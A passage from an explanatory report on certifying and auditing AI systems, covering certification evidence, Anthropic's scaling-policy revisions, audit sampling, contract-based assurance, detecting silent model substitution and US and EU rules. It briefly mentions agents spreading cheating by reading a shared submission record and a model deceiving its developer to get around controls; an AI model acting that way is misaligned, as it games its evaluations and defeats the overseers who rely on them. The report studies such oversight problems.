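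Reviewers also disliked medium-length summaries of an appraisal, which raised more questions than they answered. The reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report.

The pilot ended in September 2022, mainly for legal and practical reasons. The FDA had limited it to nine companies because a federal agency needs White House budget office approval to collect the same information from ten or more. The agency also had to use an approval route for new types of device, which left few products to study. Any special rules it wrote for a participant's product would have applied to equivalent products from companies that had not been appraised. The FDA could not require participants to provide extra information, and it decided that the program would need a new law. At least one expert had warned about this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings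 of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

The end of the pilot is therefore weak evidence against company appraisals. The pilot is not evidence for them either, because the FDA assumed that rigorous processes result in safe software. In its tests, the FDA compared two ways of reviewing a product but did not follow patients to see whether companies with better appraisals caused less harm.

### Do certified firms do better?

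Researchers have measured outcomes at organizations with management-system certificates. These certificates state that an organization runs a documented system for managing an area such as quality (ISO 9001), environmental impact (ISO 14001) or workplace safety (ISO 45001, formerly OHSAS 18001). The main difficulty is that careful firms may be more likely to apply, so certified firms could have better records even if certification changed nothing.

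Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification data from 1995 to 2016 with official injury records for US workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were indeed more likely to seek the OHSAS 18001 certificate. To separate this from the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes over time:

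effect = (after − before, certified) − (after − before, uncertified)

By this estimate, certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 percent. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the two groups, but not one that arises along with the certificate. If a new manager repairs the machines and also applies for certification, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of the repairs.

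The evidence from Spain is less encouraging. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analyzed a survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 had the same certificate:

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and it favored the uncertified firms. That difference is unreliable, however, because deaths are rare and each firm's rate appears to count equally in the average.

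One death in a ten-person firm would add about 0.05 to the certified firms' average, as much as the rate for uncertified firms. After adjusting for sector and size, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found slightly fewer minor accidents in certified firms, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5 percent of the variation. They had data from only one survey, so they could not tell whether firms became safer after certification.

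In Spain, certificates were most common in dangerous sectors, with a correlation of 0.63 across 51 subsectors between the share of certified firms and the rate of minor accidents. This is compatible with the American result, since builders may want a safety certificate more than schools do, while the safer builders are the most likely to get one. Certified Spanish building firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 for uncertified ones, but the certified firms were also larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents.

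Studies of ISO 14001 are mostly favorable. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that certification improved their compliance with environmental regulations, even after controlling for past compliance and self-selection. In a companion study of over 3,000 facilities, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* (Arimura, Darnall and colleagues, 2016) reports that the effect varies by country and type of pollution, and that standard corrections for self-selection may not be enough.

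The study closest to hospital software is of medical device factories. In *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, Gray, Anand and Roth (2015) used FDA inspections to compare plants that had a quality certificate with matched plants without one. Plants that certified early, before the standard had spread widely, followed required processes significantly better than their matches. The advantage was smaller for plants that certified late, and compliance deteriorated in the years after certification. An old certificate may therefore be a poor guide even to a firm's processes, let alone to its products.

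Certified firms probably do somewhat better on average. A buyer can use this without knowing whether certification improves firms or merely attracts good ones. A regulator who wants to make certification compulsory does need to know, because a certificate that every firm must hold no longer distinguishes careful firms from the rest.

If certification cut product failures by 20 percent, as it may do for workplace injuries, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would fall only to 1 in 125. A hospital that needs a rate of at most 1 in 1,000 would still need to see test results for the product.

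### ISO/IEC 42001 and changing commitments

The equivalent standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. The organization decides which of its activities the management system covers, adopts policies and objectives, assesses the risks of its AI and the effects on people, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside certifier then checks that the management system meets the standard.

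The certificate covers that management system, within the stated scope. It sets no limit on how often a product may fail, so two certified firms could sell medication checkers with very different miss rates. The older quality standard, ISO 9001, sets no such limit either. R&D World notes that certification applies to quality systems and that firms may not put a certification mark on a product. A hospital should read the scope first, since a firm could certify one division and buy its medical software from another.

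A management system lets the organization set many of its own targets, so its value depends on whether those targets stay fixed. Zhu's count of revised safety frameworks suggests that they often change. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

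Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement.

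The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It adds public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also adds risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers nevertheless think the company broke its commitments.

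Smaller changes can matter to an auditor too. According to Anthropic's log (2026), the company finished a round of tests in 2024 three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover. Other changes strengthened the policy, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, the fifth edition in less than five months.

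Anthropic's reasons may be good, but a buyer who relied on its promise to pause has still lost that promise. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets an outside standard. A developer that weakens its framework can remain fully compliant with it. ARI wants the US government to set minimum standards that never fall below their previous level. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI also asserts that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their commitments, but it gives no details.

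### What to sample when the product changes every week

If a product changes weekly, a process certificate gives the hospital some reason to expect that next week's release will be tested properly. But the auditor also has to examine some products, because a firm's test records may be wrong. ARI similarly argues that testing a developer's model can reveal that the company ignored a danger threshold, and that examining its practices can reveal that it never ran the tests.

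The easiest check is for the auditor to compare the fingerprints of the files in the test record with those of the files on the firm's production servers, for each of the year's 52 releases. This would catch a firm that tests one thing and sells another, as PIP did with its silicone. It would not catch a badly designed test, or a mistake about the test environment like the one behind Anthropic's break-ins.

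The auditor should therefore also rerun the tests on some releases, as in level 2 of the AI Assurance Levels. Suppose that *b* of the 52 releases are bad enough to fail a rerun, and the auditor picks *k* releases at random. The chance of missing every bad one is

C(52 − b, k) / C(52, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For monthly reruns and for nearly one every two weeks, this gives:

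| Bad releases in the year | Chance of missing them all with 12 reruns | With 23 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 56% |
| 5 | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |

Monthly reruns are good at exposing a firm that often ships bad releases, but poor at catching a single bad release. Twelve reruns of 299 orders with a severe interaction would take 3,588 orders a year. Supporting the limit of 1 in 1,000 for every release would take an outside tester 155,740. Each rerun supports only a limit of 1 in 100 for the release it covers, so the firm's own tests would still have to support the stricter limit. The auditor can use the reruns to check whether those tests are reliable. If the firm reports no misses and the auditor finds four, the auditor should stop trusting the firm's other records.

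PIP's case suggests that the auditor should sample releases without notice, use orders that the firm has never seen, and reach the checker through an ordinary customer's account so that the firm can't give the test special treatment. Since compliance declined after certification in the factories that Gray and colleagues studied, the auditor shouldn't cut the number of reruns after a good first year.

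Even so, a monthly sample may find a bad release only after pharmacists have used it for weeks. The certificate should name the events that require the auditor to test the current release at once, such as an injury, a rollback or a jump in complaints. A hospital that can't accept the remaining risk could install only the releases the auditor has retested, and get 12 updates a year instead of 52.

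## How claims at different levels can be joined, and what ends them

Even a hospital that installs only retested releases depends on claims from several parties. The developer vouches for the model, the software firm for the checker, and the hospital for its staffing. Even if all these claims are true, together they may not establish anything about patients. Engineers can combine them using a method that computer scientists call assume-guarantee reasoning.

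### Assumptions and guarantees

Under this method, whoever certifies a part states what the part will do and what has to be true of its surroundings. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, write the two statements as a contract:

K = (A, G)

The part's certifier shows that a guarantee, G, follows from a set of assumptions, A, about everything outside the part. The certifier doesn't need to know where anyone will use the part. Whoever builds it into something larger has to show that A holds there.

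McGeorge and Glomsrud keep the argument about each part separate from the argument that links it to other parts, which makes parts easier to replace. If the safety argument for a medical chatbot refers to one particular output filter, replacing that filter requires a review of the whole argument. But if the argument assumes only "a filter that misses at most 10 percent of harmful answers", the reviewer just has to check that the new filter meets this description.

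Parts can also satisfy each other's assumptions. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), a joined pair offers both parts' guarantees and needs only the assumptions that neither part meets for the other. The medication checker, for example, assumes complete patient records. If the hospital's records software guarantees them, the joined certificate doesn't need that assumption. Otherwise the assumption stays on the certificate, and somebody at the hospital has to check it.

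Some guarantees can be joined by arithmetic alone. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on binding limits for AI agents, gives the example of two payment providers under one budget. If spending through each provider stays within that provider's share, and the shares add up to no more than the budget, total spending can't exceed the budget. Failure rates are harder to join because they depend on what people ask.

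*Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) uses Concorde's tires to illustrate a well-known weakness of the method. In normal operation, the tires affect the airplane through weight, friction and heat, and an engineer could list assumptions about all three. But a disintegrating tire can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. That danger might not exist on another airplane, and nobody would find it by studying the tires alone.

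Rushby's answer, for software only, is to certify how each part behaves after other parts have failed. A thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it has to do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to withhold all answers when the filter crashes. Rushby also requires partitioning, so that a failed part can harm the others only by doing its own job badly or by sending them bad data. With language models, bad data can do a great deal of harm, because a model may treat any text as an instruction or an example. The agents in Vaid's experiments were connected only by a record of submissions, and reading it was enough to spread cheating.

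### Precedents from cars and airplanes

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop a part, called a "safety element out of context", before anyone knows which car it will go into. A supplier of brake controllers might assume that the car weighs less than 2.5 tonnes and has a light that warns the driver of a fault. The supplier develops and tests the controller on those assumptions and gives them to the carmaker, which has to check each one against the real car. If the car weighs 3 tonnes, somebody has to change the controller or the car and assess the effect.

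The developer of a general-purpose model is in a similar position, since it doesn't know what its customers will build. The certificate for model 9f3c already lists a few assumptions, such as that requests are in English and the model has no tools. The software firm broke the assumption about tools when it gave the checker access to patient records.

The precedent has limits. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the standard did not address the distinctive features of machine learning, which can create hazards even when no component malfunctions. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) notes that machine learning components still have to be integrated and tested with the other components. The carmaker therefore still has to run tests in a car, even if the supplier did much of its work without one.

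Aviation uses separate certificates for the design, the factory, the individual airplane and the airline:

| Certificate | What the authority approves | Nearest equivalent for the medication checker |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The design of an airplane model | The system certificate for checker 4.2 |
| Production | A manufacturer's ability to build copies that match the design | A check that the installed files have the tested fingerprints |
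| Airworthiness | One airplane that matches its design and is fit to fly | The certificate for one hospital's deployment |
| Operator | An airline's training, maintenance and procedures | An organizational certificate for the hospital |

None of these can replace another. An airline with excellent procedures can't carry passengers in an airplane whose design nobody has approved, and an airworthiness certificate stays valid only while the owner maintains the airplane.

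Aviation offers little support for certifying every part separately. Rushby wrote in 2001 that authorities certified airplanes as a whole because of hazards like the one from Concorde's tires. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* lists airplanes, engines and propellers as the only things the US aviation authority certifies, apart from some weak mechanisms for components. A model is perhaps most like an engine, which has its own type certificate but which the authority considers again as part of the airplane.

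### Joining three numbers at the hospital

Suppose the software firm adds a chat window to its product, where patients can ask about their medicines. All the numbers are invented. About 100 questions a day are hazardous, such as how to take a dangerous dose. The firm's tester sent the model 300 such questions and got no harmful answers. By the formula for clean trials, the model's failure rate is below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This holds only for questions like those in the test.

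An output filter then checks each answer. Its maker found that it misses 10 percent of harmful ones. The average number of harmful answers that reach patients each day is

n × p × m

where n is the number of hazardous questions, p is the model's failure rate and m is the share of its failures that the filter misses. The hospital supplies n, the model's tester p and the filter's maker m, so the result joins claims about a deployment, a model and one part of the scaffold. The table gives the upper limit as certified and after two things that could go wrong:

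| Case | Model's failure rate | Filter misses | Harmful answers per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As certified | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 36.5 |
| Fine-tuning weakens the model | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 182.5 |
| Model and filter err on the same cases | 1% | 50% | 0.5 | 182.5 |

In the fine-tuning case, the firm trains the model further, and the model's failure rate rises to 5 percent. Several of the measured rises were larger. The hospital has a good chance of noticing because the model's fingerprint changes.

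Shared errors are harder to notice because no certificate has lapsed. Suppose the filter's maker tested it on mostly blatant harmful answers from many models. This model may fail mainly when a question sounds like a request for routine medical advice, and the filter may also be less accurate on those cases. The filter could then miss half of this model's failures, even though it missed only 10 percent of the harmful answers in its maker's test.

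In contract terms, the filter's guarantee assumes that harmful answers resemble those in its test. The model's certificate limits how many failures there are but not what they look like, so nobody has shown that the filter's assumption holds. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, attaches the same condition to calculations about backup parts, such as an airplane's multiple hydraulic systems. Those calculations assume that no single flaw disables all the parts.

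Measuring m properly is difficult because the 300 tests produced no failures to run through the filter. The tester could produce some with a version of the model trained not to refuse, but its harmful answers might differ from those the real model gives. The safer option is to test the model and the filter together. If none of 2,995 hazardous questions produced a harmful answer that got past both, the hospital could rely on a combined limit of 1 in 1,000, or again 36.5 a year, without assuming anything about shared errors. Joining the two certificates needs only about a tenth as many questions, but somebody has to check the assumption about shared errors.

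The limit of 36.5 also depends on the filter's miss rate being exactly 10 percent. If the maker's test had found 10 misses among 100 harmful answers, the true rate could easily be higher. To be 95 percent confident in both rates together, the hospital could take a 97.5 percent limit for each. These limits, 1.22 percent for the model and 17.6 percent for the filter, give a combined limit of about 79 harmful answers a year.

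If a hospital wanted at most one failure a year to get past the same filter, with the same number of questions, the model's failure rate would have to be below 1 in 3,650. Showing this would take about 11,000 tests without a failure, even if the filter's 10 percent miss rate were exact.

### Which changes end which claims

A joined claim lasts only as long as the shortest-lived claim in it. The certificates for the hospital's deployment expire after three months, so any conclusion that uses one does too, even if the model's certificate has nine months left. Many changes can end it sooner:

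| Change | Unit that changes | What stays true | What needs new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Model | Findings about the old file | Refusals and other tendencies of the new file, then the system and deployment that use it |
| A new tool | System | Findings about the weights under the tested scaffolds | What the system does with the tool, in actions as well as words |
| Accumulated memory | System | Results for an empty memory | The system with memories sampled from real use |
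| New users | Deployment | Model and system limits, for the kinds of input tested | Whether the new users' requests resemble the tested ones, and whether oversight still works |
| A silent model update | Model | Findings about the old file, which the product no longer runs | Which model is running, then the same tests as after fine-tuning |
| Copied weights | Organization, whose security failed | Findings about the file, including any dangerous abilities | What the model does without filters or monitoring, and the company's security |
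| New company leadership | Organization | Findings about files and products that nobody has changed | Who can approve a release, and whether staff still follow the procedures |

A change to the model usually affects the claims about every system and deployment that uses it, but the model's certificate still holds when the users change. New leadership weakens the reason to expect that the next version will be as good, though it doesn't immediately make existing products worse.

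Accumulated memory and new users are easy to overlook because they don't involve the release of a new version. If the hospital opened the chat window to a second site with as many patients, n would double and so would the limit on harmful answers, but the software firm might never hear about it. Configuration drift is easier to catch if someone compares the installed settings with the certified ones.

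Someone also has to work out which claims a change affects. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests recording which conditions each proof depends on, so that when a payment provider changes its access policy, people can trace the contracts that rely on the old one. A hospital could keep a simpler record that lists each assumption behind its certificates and who would know first if it stopped being true. For example, the head pharmacist would know about staffing, but the firm might be the only one to know about a new prompt.

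### Checking which model is running

The table's entry for a silent update assumes that somebody notices the update, which is hard when the model runs on somebody else's servers and customers can't compare fingerprints. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, intentionally or not, replace the model it advertises with a smaller model, a compressed copy or a fine-tuned variant.

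A cooperative provider can supply evidence of which model it is running, for example by using hardware that attests which software it has loaded. Otherwise an outsider has to send test questions and compare the answers with those of the real model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods for checking coding agents often wrongly flag honest providers. Those methods compare the service with the real model in one standard configuration, but a provider may legitimately add a system prompt or switch off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Three of the six methods they tested rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off.

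Allowing a wider margin for differences doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, three permitted configurations differed from the standard one by between 4.6 and 13.5 on a standardized scale, while three versions with altered weights differed by only 1.7 to 3.1. A margin wide enough to accept all the permitted configurations would also have accepted the altered versions. When Lu and colleagues compared agents' behavior with that of the standard configuration alone, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7 to 37.0 percent, because a longer test is also better at detecting harmless differences.

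Their own method starts from a list of permitted configurations. For each configuration g, the auditor runs the real model and calculates p_g, roughly the chance that an honest service in that configuration would produce evidence as unusual as what the auditor saw. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if

max p_g ≤ 0.05

which means that no permitted configuration explains the evidence. A single configuration has to explain all of it, so a provider can't match the agent's behavior in one configuration and its answers to special probes in another.

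Across 18 settings, this check caught 97 percent of substitutes on average, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest services. It did worst on Mistral's Devstral, where most of the substitutes it missed were blends of Devstral with a sibling model. The limit on false positives applies to each check separately, so a hospital's supplier that ran one every day with a 5 percent limit could expect to wrongly accuse its provider up to 18 times a year.

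Passing this check doesn't show that a certificate still applies. Lu and colleagues permit an official 8-bit version of a model, although its file has a different fingerprint. They also permit new system prompts, which would end the certificate for checker 4.2. For assurance, the list of permitted configurations should contain only those that the safety tester examined.

For models that nobody can download, Lu and colleagues get their reference answers from the developer's own service. If the developer has silently updated the model, reference answers collected afterwards would come from the new model, and the comparison would show no difference. The safety tester should therefore collect the reference answers during the original assessment and keep them.

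The hospital would struggle to do any of this itself. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that users and outside auditors typically see only a fixed interface and can't control the prompts or read the logs. The medication checker returns only a flag or no flag, which reveals very little about the model behind it. The software firm can query the model directly, so it should run the check, and the hospital's contract should require the firm to report the result.

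### Approving changes in advance

The FDA approves some changes to medical devices in advance through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes future changes in the plan, and the agency reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

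FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, set out how it will develop and test the change and what counts as a pass, and assess the benefits and risks. The agency recommends that a plan include only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

Healthcare Dive gives the example of software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. A plan could let the manufacturer retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided tests show it detects at least as many real emergencies as before. Training it to predict instability would add a new ability and require a new application.

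For the medication checker, with invented details, a plan might read:

> The firm may replace the interaction database once a month. Before each release, it tests the checker on 2,995 fresh orders with a severe interaction and 1,000 harmless ones, and releases the new edition only if the checker meets both limits in its certificate. If the test fails, the firm may try once more with a corrected edition and fresh orders, and it reports both results. The main risk is that a new edition produces too many flags, so the firm keeps the old edition ready and restores it if pharmacists dismiss far more flags than before. Any change to the model, prompt or filter needs a new review.

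The limit on retries matters because a bad version sometimes passes by luck. If a firm tested 20 versions that each fail 1 time in 100, the chance that at least one would get through 299 trials without a failure is 64 percent. The firm could then release that version with an apparently clean record.

A plan also depends on the organization that carries it out. The FDA's guidance calls the manufacturer's quality system critical, and for devices that need premarket approval, the agency must refuse a plan if the manufacturer's methods or facilities break the quality rules. A sound process has a smaller role here than the one the FDA explored in its Pre-Cert pilot, because the firm still has to test every new version. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that each new version needs a new device identifier, which helps hospitals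 see which version they have.

These plans suit changes that the manufacturer controls. But a device built on somebody else's language model can change when the developer updates the model, and the manufacturer may not know in advance what the update will do. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. As Covington describes it, the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, not just the model inside it, and the FDA asks how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect updates. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments.

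One idea in the paper resembles a contract between model and device. A model's developer could file confidential information about it with the FDA, and device manufacturers could refer to the file in their own applications, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The file would spare the developer from answering the same questions for every device. Filing would not authorize the model for any medical use, and manufacturers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective, Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. But manufacturers can't check assumptions they aren't allowed to read, so the developer would have to share at least those.

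Change plans can also miss a decline that doesn't begin with a change to the product. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but the performance of generative AI may drift without one. The discussion paper suggests periodic benchmark tests and clinician reviews of sampled cases. The hospital could similarly plant a few dummy orders every week, whether or not the firm had announced a new version.

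## Which unit current laws and audit schemes use

A hospital can choose to plant dummy orders to check whether its software still works. A legal duty to check may depend on a model's size, a product's purpose or a company's revenue. The assessor may then examine a different unit from the one that triggered the duty.

### Models, systems and users in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets separate duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, suppliers of systems for high-risk purposes, and organizations that use those systems. It also bans some uses, such as most emotion recognition at work, whatever model is involved.

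The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts a model on the EU market. The company has to document the model, give firms that build on it the information they need, and keep both up to date. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes a "systemic risk", and the company must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The company does most of this assessment itself, although the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A model that a developer uses only for its own research may never come under these duties.

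The software firm in the medication example changed the developer's weights, so it needs to know whether it has become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 answer this with a compute test. If C is the computing power that went into the original model and C′ is the power that went into the modification, the modifier takes on a provider's duties when

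C′ > C / 3

A modifier that can't find out or estimate C uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses a systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. A modifier that exceeds the threshold for a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes.

A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change N, so the test roughly compares the amount of text used for fine-tuning with the amount used for the original training. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the firm would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion to become a provider. Its 30 million tokens of pharmacy notes would be about 1/500,000 of the original training data.

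The firm would stay far below the threshold even if fine-tuning had ruined the model's refusals. Harmless training on code nearly did this to one small Llama model. The test makes more sense for dangerous abilities, which usually take more training to add, and it spares many small firms from paperwork designed for large developers. But it's a poor guide to whether a derivative is still as safe as the original.

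The Act can still apply to the firm because of its product. A medication checker would probably be a medical device, and AI in a device that needs a certifier's approval counts as high-risk, however small the model. As the provider, the firm would have to manage the system's risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible, achieve suitable accuracy and run a quality system. A notified body, the kind of private certifier in the PIP case, would examine the product's documentation and the quality system. For most other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned the change in advance and the first assessment covered it, an exception similar to the FDA's change plans.

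The hospital would also have to follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. No outside assessor routinely checks whether the pharmacists have time to read the flags.

None of the high-risk duties bound the firm or the hospital in December 2026, because the Act's original timetable gave AI in products such as medical devices until August 2027. The original date for uses such as hiring was August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for products, so a supplier of hiring software may not yet be under them.

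### Developers defined by their models

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) puts its duties on companies it calls "frontier developers", but it defines them by the models they train. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Fine-tuning a frontier model would apparently not make the pharmacy software firm a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power the firm itself has used.

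A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which should reduce the silent revisions that Zhu found. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of these models, normally every three months.

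SB 53's framework and internal-use summaries concern the organization, while its release reports concern the model. But the organizational duties extend only to frontier models. SB 53 doesn't require a large developer's framework to cover a small, capable model like o1-mini if its training took fewer than 10^26 operations, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid would.

The revenue test would also miss a startup that spent billions of dollars on a frontier model before it earned much. The startup would have to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model on release, but it would not need a framework or have to publish its risk assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover it.

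The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The list of reportable incidents is also narrow. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a model breaks into another company's systems but hurts nobody and does limited damage, the developer has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test meant to provoke it and have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

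SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. A developer's framework has to describe its approach to using third parties, but the developer could write that it rarely uses them. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state lets companies design their own safeguards because they have much of the expertise, but asks for the evidence and checks their claims. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California's SB 53*. For a company that barely counts as large, the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

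Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, adds that developers must publish a framework, update it annually, and publish a report before they deploy a new or modified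 frontier model. It describes the auditor's job as verifying that a company follows state law and its safety protocols. That is mostly what ARI calls compliance assurance, so the auditor may not have to decide whether the framework's tests are the right ones.

### Rules for the auditors

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed two laws on who can audit AI. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, StateScoop reports. It also bars anyone from offering or conducting an AI audit without registering, according to the Transparency Coalition.

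These laws regulate auditors, whom none of the four units covers, and leave the choice of unit largely open. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to write the standards, and those groups could decide that an assessment covers a set of weights, a product or both. A committee analysis for the California Assembly, apparently of an earlier version of the bill, described an "advanced safety standard" for an AI "system or model", which suggests that one standard might apply to either. If the final standards treat the two alike, a registered auditor could test only a model's weights and issue a report that a hospital mistakes for an assessment of the product it uses.

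Virginia's legislature asked a commission to study how the state might license AI auditors, and the study could lead to a bill in early 2027.

### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers may let the government check their most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). The unit is a system about to be released, so the check comes too late to address anything that happens during development.

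The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, uses the company as the unit instead. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment, and a committee of independent board members oversees the arrangement.

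The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) has an outside auditor assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The auditor therefore checks the company's controls against the company's own intentions. If a developer intends to review 1 percent of its internal agents' actions, an auditor could truthfully report that the review operates as intended even though nobody reviews the other 99 percent.

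On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. This wording could mean that the auditor monitors the models as well as the controls, which would be a different and much larger job. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will aim to convene the board committee by the same date. An auditor hired on time may have to wait a month for the standards that the controls are supposed to meet.

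Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor, since one might buy a few weeks of tests and another several years of inspection. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these details.

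The accord creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws may follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

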